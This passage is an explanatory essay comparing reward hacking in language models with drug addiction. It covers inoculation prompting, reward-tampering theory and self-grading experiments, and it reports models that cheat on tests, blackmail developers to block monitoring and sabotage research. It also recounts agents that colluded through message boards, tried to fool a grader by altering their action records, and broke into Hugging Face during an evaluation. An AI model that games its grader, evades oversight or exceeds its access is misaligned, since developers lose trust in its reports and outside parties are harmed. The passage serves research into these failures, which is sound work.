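In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B. They used GRPO to train the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, similar to those in ImpossibleBench. The prompt included hints on how to cheat, including by the ten-line method.

The researchers then combined several tests of misconduct into one score, with higher scores meaning worse behavior. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would monitor its internal workings. Scores rose as the models learned to cheat, and the five trained models ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

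In a variant of the experiment, the wider misconduct caused by cheating stopped rising once the model was cheating on every attempt. This follows from the advantage formula, because a group of equal scores does not change the parameters.

Other attempts had weaker results. In an earlier replication with the openly available Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, most of the models learned to cheat, but their conduct elsewhere worsened only in some runs and mainly on two of the tests. In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat on a wide range of coding tasks without hints or documents to teach them how, and they also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks. They scored about zero on the tests of misconduct that Anthropic had used, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. Neither model was immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it after supervised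 training on bad examples.

The difference may come from how the models learned about cheating. Documents about reward hacking could teach a model to treat it as a single trait that people disapprove of, whereas a model that finds dozens of tricks on its own may learn only the tricks. Nobody has yet tested this properly. Studies that fail to find the effect are also less likely to be published, so the literature probably makes it look more reliable than it is.

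### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Two groups introduced a simple countermeasure in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). During training, the developer adds a sentence to the prompt that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, then removes the sentence after training.

In the delivery-date example, the added sentence might be "Passing the tests is all that matters here, and any method is fine." This changes only the prompt. The model still writes the ten lines, the grader still gives them full marks, and the update still makes them more probable.

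MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training the model with a sentence that condoned cheating reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model went on cheating. One such sentence was "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". In Jose and Stastny's replication, models trained this way scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that the earlier replication found no measurable benefit, but its models had shown so little misconduct that there was not much to reduce.

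The method also works on models that learn by imitation. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example from *School of Reward Hacks*. The trained models misbehaved much less in general, but still cheated in the way the examples showed.

Wichers and colleagues got a different result when they trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on solutions that returned the expected answer for one visible test and failed on other inputs. Their added sentence asked for that kind of code. Afterwards the model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained on the same examples without the sentence. The two results are compatible if such a sentence mainly reduces the behavior it names, since the one Tan and colleagues used named malice and the models' general malice fell.

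When the method is used in reinforcement learning, a model told that cheating is acceptable tries it more often, so it may learn to cheat sooner.

### Why one sentence makes a difference

MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that whether cheating spreads to other misbehaviour depends on what the cheating implies about whoever does it. If you read that a programmer had faked his test results, you would probably conclude that he was dishonest, and you might expect him to pad his expenses as well. If you then learned that his manager had asked him to find ways to fool the tests, you would drop that conclusion. A language model has read a great deal of text in which people who cheat also behave badly in other ways, so training it to cheat may push it towards the rest of that character, unless it has been told that the cheating is allowed.

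The best evidence for this comes from Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code. They made a second training set with the same insecure answers, but in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Models trained on this set showed no broad misconduct on the standard tests.

Tan and colleagues offer a more mechanical reason. If a sentence in the prompt already makes the behaviour likely, the examples are less surprising and training has less to change. To take invented numbers, suppose a model cheats in 2 per cent of attempts with the ordinary prompt, which is odds of 1 to 49. To raise that to 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, training has to multiply the odds by 931. If the permissive sentence alone raises the rate to 50 per cent, training has to multiply the odds by only 19. The same final rate of cheating can then require a much smaller change to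 the model, with less to spill over into other behaviour.

Some of the results fit this second reason better than the first. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" does not give permission for any behaviour, and a model that took it as a description of its own character should have ended up worse. Wichers and colleagues also found that the sentences that drew out the most bad behaviour before training usually protected best when used in training. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure it. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of that project says the original theory was about matching the instructions to the behaviour that training rewards. The member now thinks the method works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

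A third possibility is that the meaning of the prompt hardly matters. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed sentence can stop a trait from spreading. On this account, the model learns to show the trait when it sees the sentence, which is removed after training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds that a fixed prompt can make good traits depend on it in the same way, so the developer may lose them along with the misconduct.

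This can't be the whole explanation, because the wording does matter. Tan and colleagues tried a sentence that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it gave no protection. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse than instructions to cheat.

Jose and Stastny tested the idea of permission most directly, by trying to give the model a lasting belief that reward hacking was acceptable. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then praised reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than those of every model trained without the documents.

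Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents were too weak to override what the model had learned from the far larger amount of text in its original training. Another set of documents did create a new association, linking reward hacking to judging actions purely by their outcomes. The model that learned to cheat after reading them also began to answer ethical questions that way. So associations do seem to influence which behaviors spread, as MacDiarmid and colleagues propose, but what a model says about cheating doesn't reliably show which associations it has. Jose and Stastny tested only one model on one set of problems, and a larger or better-aimed set of documents might have succeeded.

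### When the misconduct comes back

Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which the assistant gave personal details matching Adolf Hitler's when the user asked for answers in a particular format. Without inoculation, the trained models said their name was Hitler in 31 per cent of responses to prompts with that format. When the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added during training, most of the models almost never did so. But when the experimenters included the sentence in test prompts, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could trigger the behaviour.

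These experiments used supervised training, and the problem may be smaller in the kind of training Anthropic used. The original sentence brought out misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1 had learned from its own responses to trivia questions, which is closer to reinforcement learning, and 21.6 per cent of the time when it had learned from another model's. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. Reward hacking may also be easier to explain away than a Hitler persona because it is less strongly linked with evil.

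*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain why such odd prompts work. In two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, a prompt was more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal state was a better predictor than similarity of wording. This finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish whether the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

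A drug user who walks past the place where he used to buy cocaine may feel a craving for the first time in weeks. In both the drug user and the model, a learned behaviour that is absent in one setting returns in another, so good behaviour in the first setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in the second.

### How addiction narrows a life

Addiction spreads through a person's life differently, by displacing other activities. One of the criteria for a substance use disorder in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, is that the person gives up or cuts back important social, work or leisure activities because of the drug. The man who uses cocaine every day stops seeing his sister because the drug takes his time and money. Other activities may also lose their appeal, as food does in Dezfouli and colleagues' model.

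A language model's tasks do not compete for time in this way. It can write ten dishonest lines for one customer and still have all the time it needs to write a good essay for another. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the model that cheated also began to misbehave in new ways, but nothing suggests that the cheating displaced its other work.

Another difference is that the man's extra misconduct serves his original habit, since he spends the rent money on cocaine. The model that sabotaged a research tool did not receive a higher score for doing so, and the tool played no part in its training. Che and Wu's models, which neglected their tasks to pursue a displayed number, are probably closest to the man's behaviour.

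### Belief and setting change what a drug does

Experiments on people and animals suggest that what a user learns from a drug can depend on what the user believes about it, even though a molecule produces the signal. This limits how sharply drug addiction can be contrasted with reward hacking.

Volkow and colleagues gave the stimulant methylphenidate to people who used cocaine, sometimes telling them what it was and sometimes leading them to expect a placebo. When the users expected the drug, it raised their brain metabolism about 50 per cent more and they reported a stronger high, according to *Expectation Enhances the Regional Brain Metabolic and the Reinforcing Effects of Stimulants in Cocaine Abusers* (2003).

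Belief can alter the brain's learning signals. In *Belief about nicotine selectively modulates value and reward prediction error signals in smokers* (2015), Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues had smokers smoke a cigarette and then play an investment game in a brain scanner. When the smokers believed that a nicotine cigarette had contained no nicotine, the striatum responded much less to reward prediction errors in the game. This is the closest human parallel to inoculation prompting, since a sentence from the experimenter changed how strongly the same chemical affected these signals. But the errors came from gains and losses in the game, so the experiment does not show that smokers who believe a cigarette is free of nicotine fail to learn from the nicotine itself.

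The setting can affect whether a dose of heroin kills. In *Heroin "Overdose" Death* (1982), Siegel, Hinson and colleagues gave rats gradually larger doses of heroin in one room, then a very large dose in either the same room or a different one. About 32 per cent died in the familiar room and 64 per cent in the unfamiliar one, compared with 96 per cent of rats that had never had heroin before. Siegel proposes that the animal learns to expect the drug in certain surroundings, and its body begins to counteract the dose before it takes effect.

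Drug use can also spread from one drug to another. *Molecular Mechanism for a Gateway Drug* (Levine et al., 2011) reports that mice given nicotine for a week, and then cocaine alongside it, responded more strongly to the cocaine than mice given no nicotine. Reversing the order did not have this effect. The researchers traced the change to how nicotine alters gene activity in the striatum. People who use one drug are more likely to use another, though shared circumstances and temperament explain some of that.

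### Where the contrast holds

These experiments show that meaning matters in drug use as well as in models. A person's expectations change how strongly a drug acts, and the surroundings change how the body responds to it. Addiction can also broaden as well as narrow, since one drug can prime a person for another.

The two effects still have different causes. Nicotine made the mice more responsive to cocaine by changing cells that both drugs act on, which doesn't require the mice to have any idea of what smokers are like. Cheating made Anthropic's model more willing to sabotage research, most likely because people write about cheating and sabotage as things the same sort of character would do.

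Permission also has much less effect on people. Some patients who take opioid painkillers on a doctor's instructions become addicted, even though they have done nothing wrong and have no reason to think badly of themselves. Permission did not stop the models from learning to cheat either, at least in reinforcement learning, but mostly changed what else they learned.

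## Artificial agents given access to their own reward

Some artificial learners can access their own reward, which a coding model in ordinary training cannot do. Researchers have studied these learners in theory and in simulation. This access made several of them do badly at their tasks, but it did not by itself make them behave like addicts.

### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

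*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The reward function is usually a program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent tampers with the function if it rewrites the program or changes the number that comes out, and with the input if it feeds the program false information. For instance, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination.

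They cite pleasure-giving drugs and Olds and Milner's electrodes as examples of tampering with the reward function, and virtual-reality headsets as an example of tampering with its input. They exclude gaming, in which an agent earns reward from an intact function by doing something its designer didn't intend, such as the coding model's ten lines.

Cocaine fits this scheme less neatly than it seems to, because the scheme covers only the steps up to the reward and, in Redish's model, the drug acts one step later, on the prediction error.

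An agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward function if it can do so and would receive more reward as a result. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent visits, but the agent can also change the reward function itself by using two tiles. An agent that maximises future reward uses the tiles so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects them all.

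One remedy is to build an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by planning to change that function. But if the agent is rewarded for collecting rocks and foresees that the user will correct it to collect diamonds instead, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. To get an agent that accepts the correction and collects diamonds, the designers must make it plan as though its reward function will never change.

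Hibbard (2013) applies similar reasoning to himself in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict that the drug would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now. This explains well why someone who has never used a drug turns it down. It works less well for the man in Ainslie's example, who planned to stay clean but preferred cocaine when Friday came. Judging a choice by present values is poor protection when those values change as the drug gets closer.

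### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what ideally intelligent agents would do if they could control their own inputs. These agents have unlimited computing power and choose the best available plan. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world and can replace anything the agent perceives, including its reward.

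An agent that seeks reward will set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It will do so at the latest when its estimate of the probability that the box exists passes

1 / (2 − *r*),

where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is about 67 per cent, and if *r* is 0.9, it is about 91 per cent. Better ordinary rewards make the agent demand more certainty, but once it is sure of the box, nothing short of the maximum will keep it away. Most of Lenoir and colleagues' rats, by contrast, gave up cocaine for sweet water.

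Ring and Orseau also considered agents with other aims. A goal-seeking agent uses the box to make its goal appear achieved, and a prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its inputs predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares the reward-seeking agent to a human drug user but notes that the agent can still reason and take in information from the world. The paper considers agents that seek goals or predictions more like drug users, because they have to blind themselves to the world.

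The resemblance weakens further when the environment can alter or delete the agent's program. Ring and Orseau argue that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent then behaves as if its only purpose were to survive, because it must stay intact to keep receiving its reward. By this standard, a person who stops eating because of a drug does a poor job of maximising future reward.

Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the original rat experiment, since in both cases an action raises the subject's reward. But Olds's rats had to press the lever to learn what it did, and the experience changed their brains. Ring and Orseau's agent uses the box because it has calculated that this is the best plan, so researchers have to train a learning agent to see whether it can acquire something like an addiction.

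### A snake with a drug

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a 2018 experiment with the video game Snake. The snake moved around an eight-by-eight grid and died if it hit a wall or its own body. It started four squares long and could eat seeds or "drugs". A seed earned 20 points and made the snake one square longer, while a drug earned *k* times as many points and made it *u* squares longer. The extra length was the drug's drawback, because a long snake soon runs out of room.

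In one version (*k* = 6, *u* = 8), a drug gave 120 points immediately but used up eight of the 60 free squares. That is 15 points a square, compared with 20 for a seed. A snake that filled the grid by eating only seeds would earn 1,200 points, and one that ate only drugs would earn about 900. The researchers called a policy addictive if it compulsively pursued short-term reward even though this lowered the long-term total.

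The snake learned by Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each situation. The researchers derived a condition that should be enough to make the learned policy addictive:

(*k* − 1)/γ > *n*² − *L*₀

Here γ is the discount factor, *n* is the width of the grid and *L*₀ is the snake's starting length. The left side reflects how much more reward the drug gives than a seed, and the right side is the greatest number of seeds the snake could eat. A second condition, that *k* is smaller than *u*, makes the drug a bad choice in the long run.

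Artificial snakes were trained 20 times in each of three versions of the experiment. When the drug gave no reward, the snakes mostly ate seeds and scored best. When it gave 1.5 or 6 times as much reward as a seed, they scored lower and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference was not significant.

The researchers say that the version with *k* = 6 met both conditions, but it did not meet the first. With γ at 0.9, the left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 60. To meet both conditions, *k* would have to be above 55 and *u* higher still, so a single drug would nearly fill the grid. The first condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores discounting on the right side, so an addictive policy is still possible when the condition is not met. But the experiment did not test the theory as intended.

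The behaviour is also far from compulsive. The snakes ate both items about equally and reached only a mediocre score, which the researchers suggest more exploration during training could fix. Although they introduce Redish's theory, in which a drug produces a surge that learning cannot cancel, their drug is only a larger ordinary reward. A snake with enough practice would therefore learn what the drug was worth.

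### A reward with a ceiling

*Satisfied, Not Solving*, from November 2026, tests a reward modelled on biological needs. The agent has three needs (to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors), and each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent's drive, *D*, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 0.75. On each move the agent receives

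*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

The agent gains reward when its drive falls and loses reward when its drive rises. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel out, so the total reward from these changes equals the starting drive minus the final drive and can never exceed 0.75. The agent can also earn up to 1 point for its task of picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal within 640 moves.

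The experimenter then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. The agent earns the full 0.75 by using it on the first move, but gains nothing overall by using it again. If each need then grows to 0.1, the drive rises to 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03, which the next reset only recovers. The best plan is to reset once or twice and also do the task. This plan was worth at least 1.46 after discounting on every layout the experimenter checked.

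Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the counts were 20 of 20 without the reset and 0 of 20 with it. The agents that failed with the reset available typically earned about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned.

These agents scored poorly on their own reward, which makes them look more like addicts than the coding model does. But they did not use the reset compulsively. Their choices among the seven available actions were close to random, and purely random choices would include the reset on about 14 per cent of moves. The agents used it on only 6 to 10 per cent of moves when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster.

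Most of the agents that failed had never learned the task. Of 77 runs in which the agent reached the goal and later failed, only seven showed partial learning before the decline. The paper's untested explanation is that even random resets keep the needs low, so the agent gets most of the 0.75 without learning anything, and these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The man who uses cocaine every day, by contrast, had to learn to hold down a job and visit his sister before the drug could displace those activities.

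A small penalty for using the reset solved the problem. Agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per reset, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. The experimenter had predicted that most agents would keep using the reset at the higher penalty and fail the task. The apparent contrast with compulsive drug use may reflect when the penalty began. The agents faced it from the start of training, whereas rats that ignored shocks to get cocaine did so only after prolonged use. A closer test would let an agent use the reset freely for a long time before adding the penalty.

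The most addict-like behaviour appeared in agents that had no reset. Some repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved one need. This happened in none of the runs in which needs grew slowly, but in 18 of 20 at one of the fastest rates. In replays of agents trained at an even faster rate, the agents relieved this need while the other two stayed near their maximum. These agents earned an average discounted reward of −0.94, although completing the task would have earned at least 0.97.

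This behaviour resembles addiction in that one need gets all the attention at the expense of the others. But it disappeared when the experimenter turned off advantage normalisation, a step that rescales the training signal. In the second task, agents also began repeating pick-ups early in training but then almost always stopped.

### Language models that grade themselves

The 2025 study *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gave language models a simpler form of access by letting them set their own reward. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded each of its answers from 0 to 1 and received the grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but an external measure set the reward. In a control condition,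 it gave no grade.

The researchers first proved that cheating is the better choice under three conditions: cheating always earns the maximum reward of 1, an honest attempt earns at most some lower amount *r*, and cheating is always possible. The advantage of cheating over an honest attempt is then at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent cares about the future. If honest summaries earn 0.2, for instance, the advantage is at least 0.8 each time.

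The results fit this prediction, most clearly for summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the grades rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Averaged over the summaries, the gap between grade and quality was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so about 0.37 of the gap came from Llama's control over its reward.

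The rest may be overconfidence, but it may also be due to a harsh measure. The researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases they share with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can get a low score. Grade inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

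A model that can set its own reward could write an excellent summary and still give itself a reward of 1, so cheating doesn't conflict with doing the task well. But because the reward no longer depends on the summary, training does little to improve the model's summaries. Poor summaries leave the developer worse off but don't lower the model's reward.

Setting its own reward also does not give the model anything like the surge Redish modeled. The study calculated each advantage by subtracting a running average of earlier rewards from the current reward, so the advantage falls to 0 once the model always gives itself a 1.

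### Tampering that models learn from other tasks

The self-grading models only had to write a number. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to exploit one kind of task and then looks for ways to tamper with its reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* summarises a 2024 finding by Denison and colleagues that this can happen with language models trained in environments they could game.

Related findings followed in 2025, when MacDiarmid and colleagues' model went from cheating to sabotage and o3 replaced a grader. *Satisfied, Not Solving* also cites a 2026 study in which Çağatan and Zhao put language-model agents in text versions of simple worlds built for testing AI safety, where the agents also gamed their objectives. Reinforcement learning locked them into locally rewarding strategies before they had found safer ones. The researchers tried to correct this by rewarding more varied behaviour,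 but small rewards for variety had no effect and large ones made training unstable.

### What an artificial addict would need

The snake, the agent with needs and the self-grading models share three features with a drug user:

- They have access to something that raises their reward without the good the reward stood for.
- Whether they get that reward depends on their own actions.
- They go on learning from the result, at least until training ends.

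They differ in whether learning can cancel the extra reward, and in who is worse off.

| Learner | How it raises its reward | Can learning cancel the effect? | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | Eats an item that pays more | Yes, once it predicts the payment | The snake, in long-term score |
| Agent with needs | Resets its needs | Yes, and the total has a ceiling | The agent, in total reward |
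| Self-grading model | Writes a high grade | Yes, once the average catches up | The developer |
| Cocaine user, in Redish's model | Takes the drug | No | The user |

None of the artificial learners has everything in the last row. To model addiction more closely, an engineer would have to add a drug-like surge that learning could not cancel, and give the agent other goals that it already pursued competently, so that it had something to lose. The engineer would then have to introduce a punishment after the habit had formed, to test whether the behaviour was compulsive.

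Even an agent that tampers with its reward might not be pursuing reward. A self-grading model could learn to write "1" in the space for a grade without learning that the number affects its training. The experiments show that reward can strengthen tampering, but they don't settle the separate dispute over whether learners come to pursue reward for its own sake.

### Reward as a cause and as an aim

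In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that trained agents will generally not come to value reward above all else. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, someone who would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza than the pizza itself is a reward optimiser when it comes to pizza.

In his account, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it. If you enjoy a slice of pizza with friends, you become more likely to think "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". You become more of a reward optimiser only if you were already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

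He applies this to an AI system whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the system later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has given it no reason to, because it has never acted in order to have the button pressed. Pressing the button might also make the system lose its goal of putting rubbish in the bin, which is a reason not to press it.

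Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at genetic fitness.

Turner's passage on drugs concerns theorems that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. Suppose cocaine is worth 100 and is 20 steps away, pizza next door is worth 5, and each step multiplies value by 0.9. After enough repetitions, setting out for the cocaine has a value of about 12, which is more than the pizza is worth, so the learner skips the pizza and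 heads for the cocaine.

Your learning algorithm cannot force you to become a drug addict, though Turner says it could if the theorems applied to people. They don't apply because their guarantees depend on thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. A person can hear about cocaine, predict what it would do and never try it. Turner therefore advises keeping the reward button away from an AI system until it can predict the effects of pressing it, and in a footnote he gives similar advice about keeping cocaine out of a child's crib.

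This argument is strongest before the first dose. The snake had no such protection, because it acted almost entirely at random at the start of training and was bound to eat the drug. Olds's rats pressed the lever by accident. Language models are harder to classify, because the text they are trained on before reinforcement learning describes cheating, so they may try it early on.

### The limits of the argument

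In a note added in 2023, Turner said that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. A model-free learner adjusts how likely it is to take each action without predicting what the action will lead to. He names REINFORCE, which the self-grading study used, and PPO, which was used to train the agents with needs. He thought the main lessons would carry over to other methods, but he had not yet tried to analyse what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text.

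He also concedes that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake and that many seem to care about it weakly. Since people are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant sense, he considers this the strongest remaining evidence that an agent could come to value reward. He concludes that such agents are possible but are not the default result of training.

Addiction is a less clear example of this concession than it may seem. A man who craves cocaine wants cocaine, and he may know nothing about dopamine. By Turner's own reasoning, the drug could have strengthened his routines for finding and taking it without making him want reward itself.

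### Planning agents and imperfect graders

Turner's argument is harder to defend for agents that plan, because they can predict that tampering would bring reward without ever having tried it. In the discussion below the essay, Jacob Cannell argues that an agent clever enough to foresee how a reward would change it can also foresee the reward, and will normally pursue it. Turner answers that people recognised vices as traps, and often avoided them, long before they knew anything about reward circuits.

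Whether an agent that can plan will tamper with its reward depends on how it evaluates its plans. Ring and Orseau's agent evaluates them by the reward it expects to receive, so it uses the delusion box. An agent that evaluates plans by what it currently values may avoid the box, as Hibbard refuses methamphetamine.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raises a different objection in the same discussion. He argues that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. In his view, limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched the task perfectly.

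This objection has some force because real graders make mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of the tests in a coding model's training accept only a wrong answer. A model that always writes correct programs fails those tests, while a model that works out which answer each test accepts can pass them all. When the two approaches compete on a faulty test, the training update favours the second. In Turner's maze the reward matches the task, so the maze cannot show whether training would favour seeking reward or doing the task when the two conflict.

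Steven Byrnes, another participant, replies that an agent might come to care about the task during early training, when doing the task is mostly what earns reward. If it understood its situation well enough by then, it could avoid experiences that would change what it cared about. Regularisation, which limits how much training changes a model, might also preserve the earlier aim despite a small loss of reward.

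### Do frontier models reason about their graders?

Some recent language models clearly reason about how their work will be scored. OpenAI's models wrote out plans to fool particular tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to expose hidden tests, which is hard to explain unless it represented them in some way.

This behaviour could come from a model that pursues reward or from one that has learned to treat passing tests as its task. The difference matters to developers because a model focused on passing tests has no reason to cheat where there are none, but one that pursues reward might try to influence anything that could affect its future training, including the people who judge its work.

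In ImpossibleBench, a model cannot both follow the instructions and pass the tests, which is close to the choice in Turner's definition. Stricter wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks. The tests were still just as easy to cheat on, so a fixed desire to pass them does not explain the drop. But a model that wanted reward might also cheat less if it took the strict wording as a sign that the real grader would punish cheating, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 was seeking reward.

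Che and Wu's experiment provides more direct evidence that training can create a lasting aim, because their models kept pursuing a displayed number in unfamiliar domains. But that number was not the advantage used to update the models' parameters, so the result shows only that a model can learn to seek a visible sign of success, not that it seeks reward.

Evaluations of finished models reveal dispositions that training left behind, but they do not show what a model would do to get further reward. This limitation also applies to the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. To test whether a model pursues further reward, researchers could truthfully tell it which of two actions training will reward, vary which action that is, and see whether the model follows the reward when it conflicts with the task.

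*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a reason to make such tests realistic. It warns that a model which understands its situation might inflate the grades it gives itself, even when they don't affect its reward, to influence whether people deploy it. Removing the direct link between grade and reward worked for the two small models, but it would not remove the motive to influence deployment.

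### Reward as evidence of value

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reward signals are evidence of value. Standard reinforcement learning uses one number both to teach the agent and to define what it should pursue. De Font-Reaulx thinks these roles are separate in people and other animals.

He compares reward to sight. You use the light on your retina to judge how far away a tree is, but you perceive the tree's distance rather than the light itself. Similarly, the pleasant taste of food updates your estimate of how good the food is for you. He calls this kind of goodness basic value, meaning whatever quantity your mind is trying to estimate and pursue. He does not claim that anything in the world corresponds to it, since you can explain the behaviour of someone who pursues holiness without assuming that holiness exists.

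On this view, a drug or an electrode produces misleading evidence about what an agent wants. A rational agent that knows where the evidence came from can discount it, as a person can discount an optical illusion. It would have no reason to tamper with its own reward, because doing so would only deceive it. Reflection can also correct a value directly. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less.

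The proposal explains why a person can crave a drug and still think it bad for them, which is hard to account for if reward defines what is good for the person. It is less successful at explaining why the craving lasts. Many people who use cocaine know exactly where the high comes from and still learn to want the drug. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them.

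De Font-Reaulx shows that temporal-difference learning can still find the true values if the reward signal is noisy but right on average. If the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness stands in for healthy eating, the estimates never settle on the true values. Addiction could then be a conflict between a slow learning process that accepts the drug's signal and a reflective process that rejects it.

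Identifying a signal as misleading offers even less protection to a language model in training. The training software updates the model's parameters based on the score, regardless of whether the model would judge that score to be deserved. In METR's tests, o3 identified a plan to cheat as contrary to the user's intention. If such a plan earned a high score in training, the update would still reinforce it.

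## The agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to pass the test. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August. The same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

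### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and at least some of these were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it gave many agents enough computing budget to work for days.

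OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. On 8 July, some agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

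According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a cheat within four hours that gave them the correct flag for any task without using the intended flaw. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool that check, such as altering the records of their own actions.

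The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, and most joined on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's version of the test did not have the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

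### What the agents wanted

OpenAI's technical report says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who also investigated, conclude that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When Sol had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

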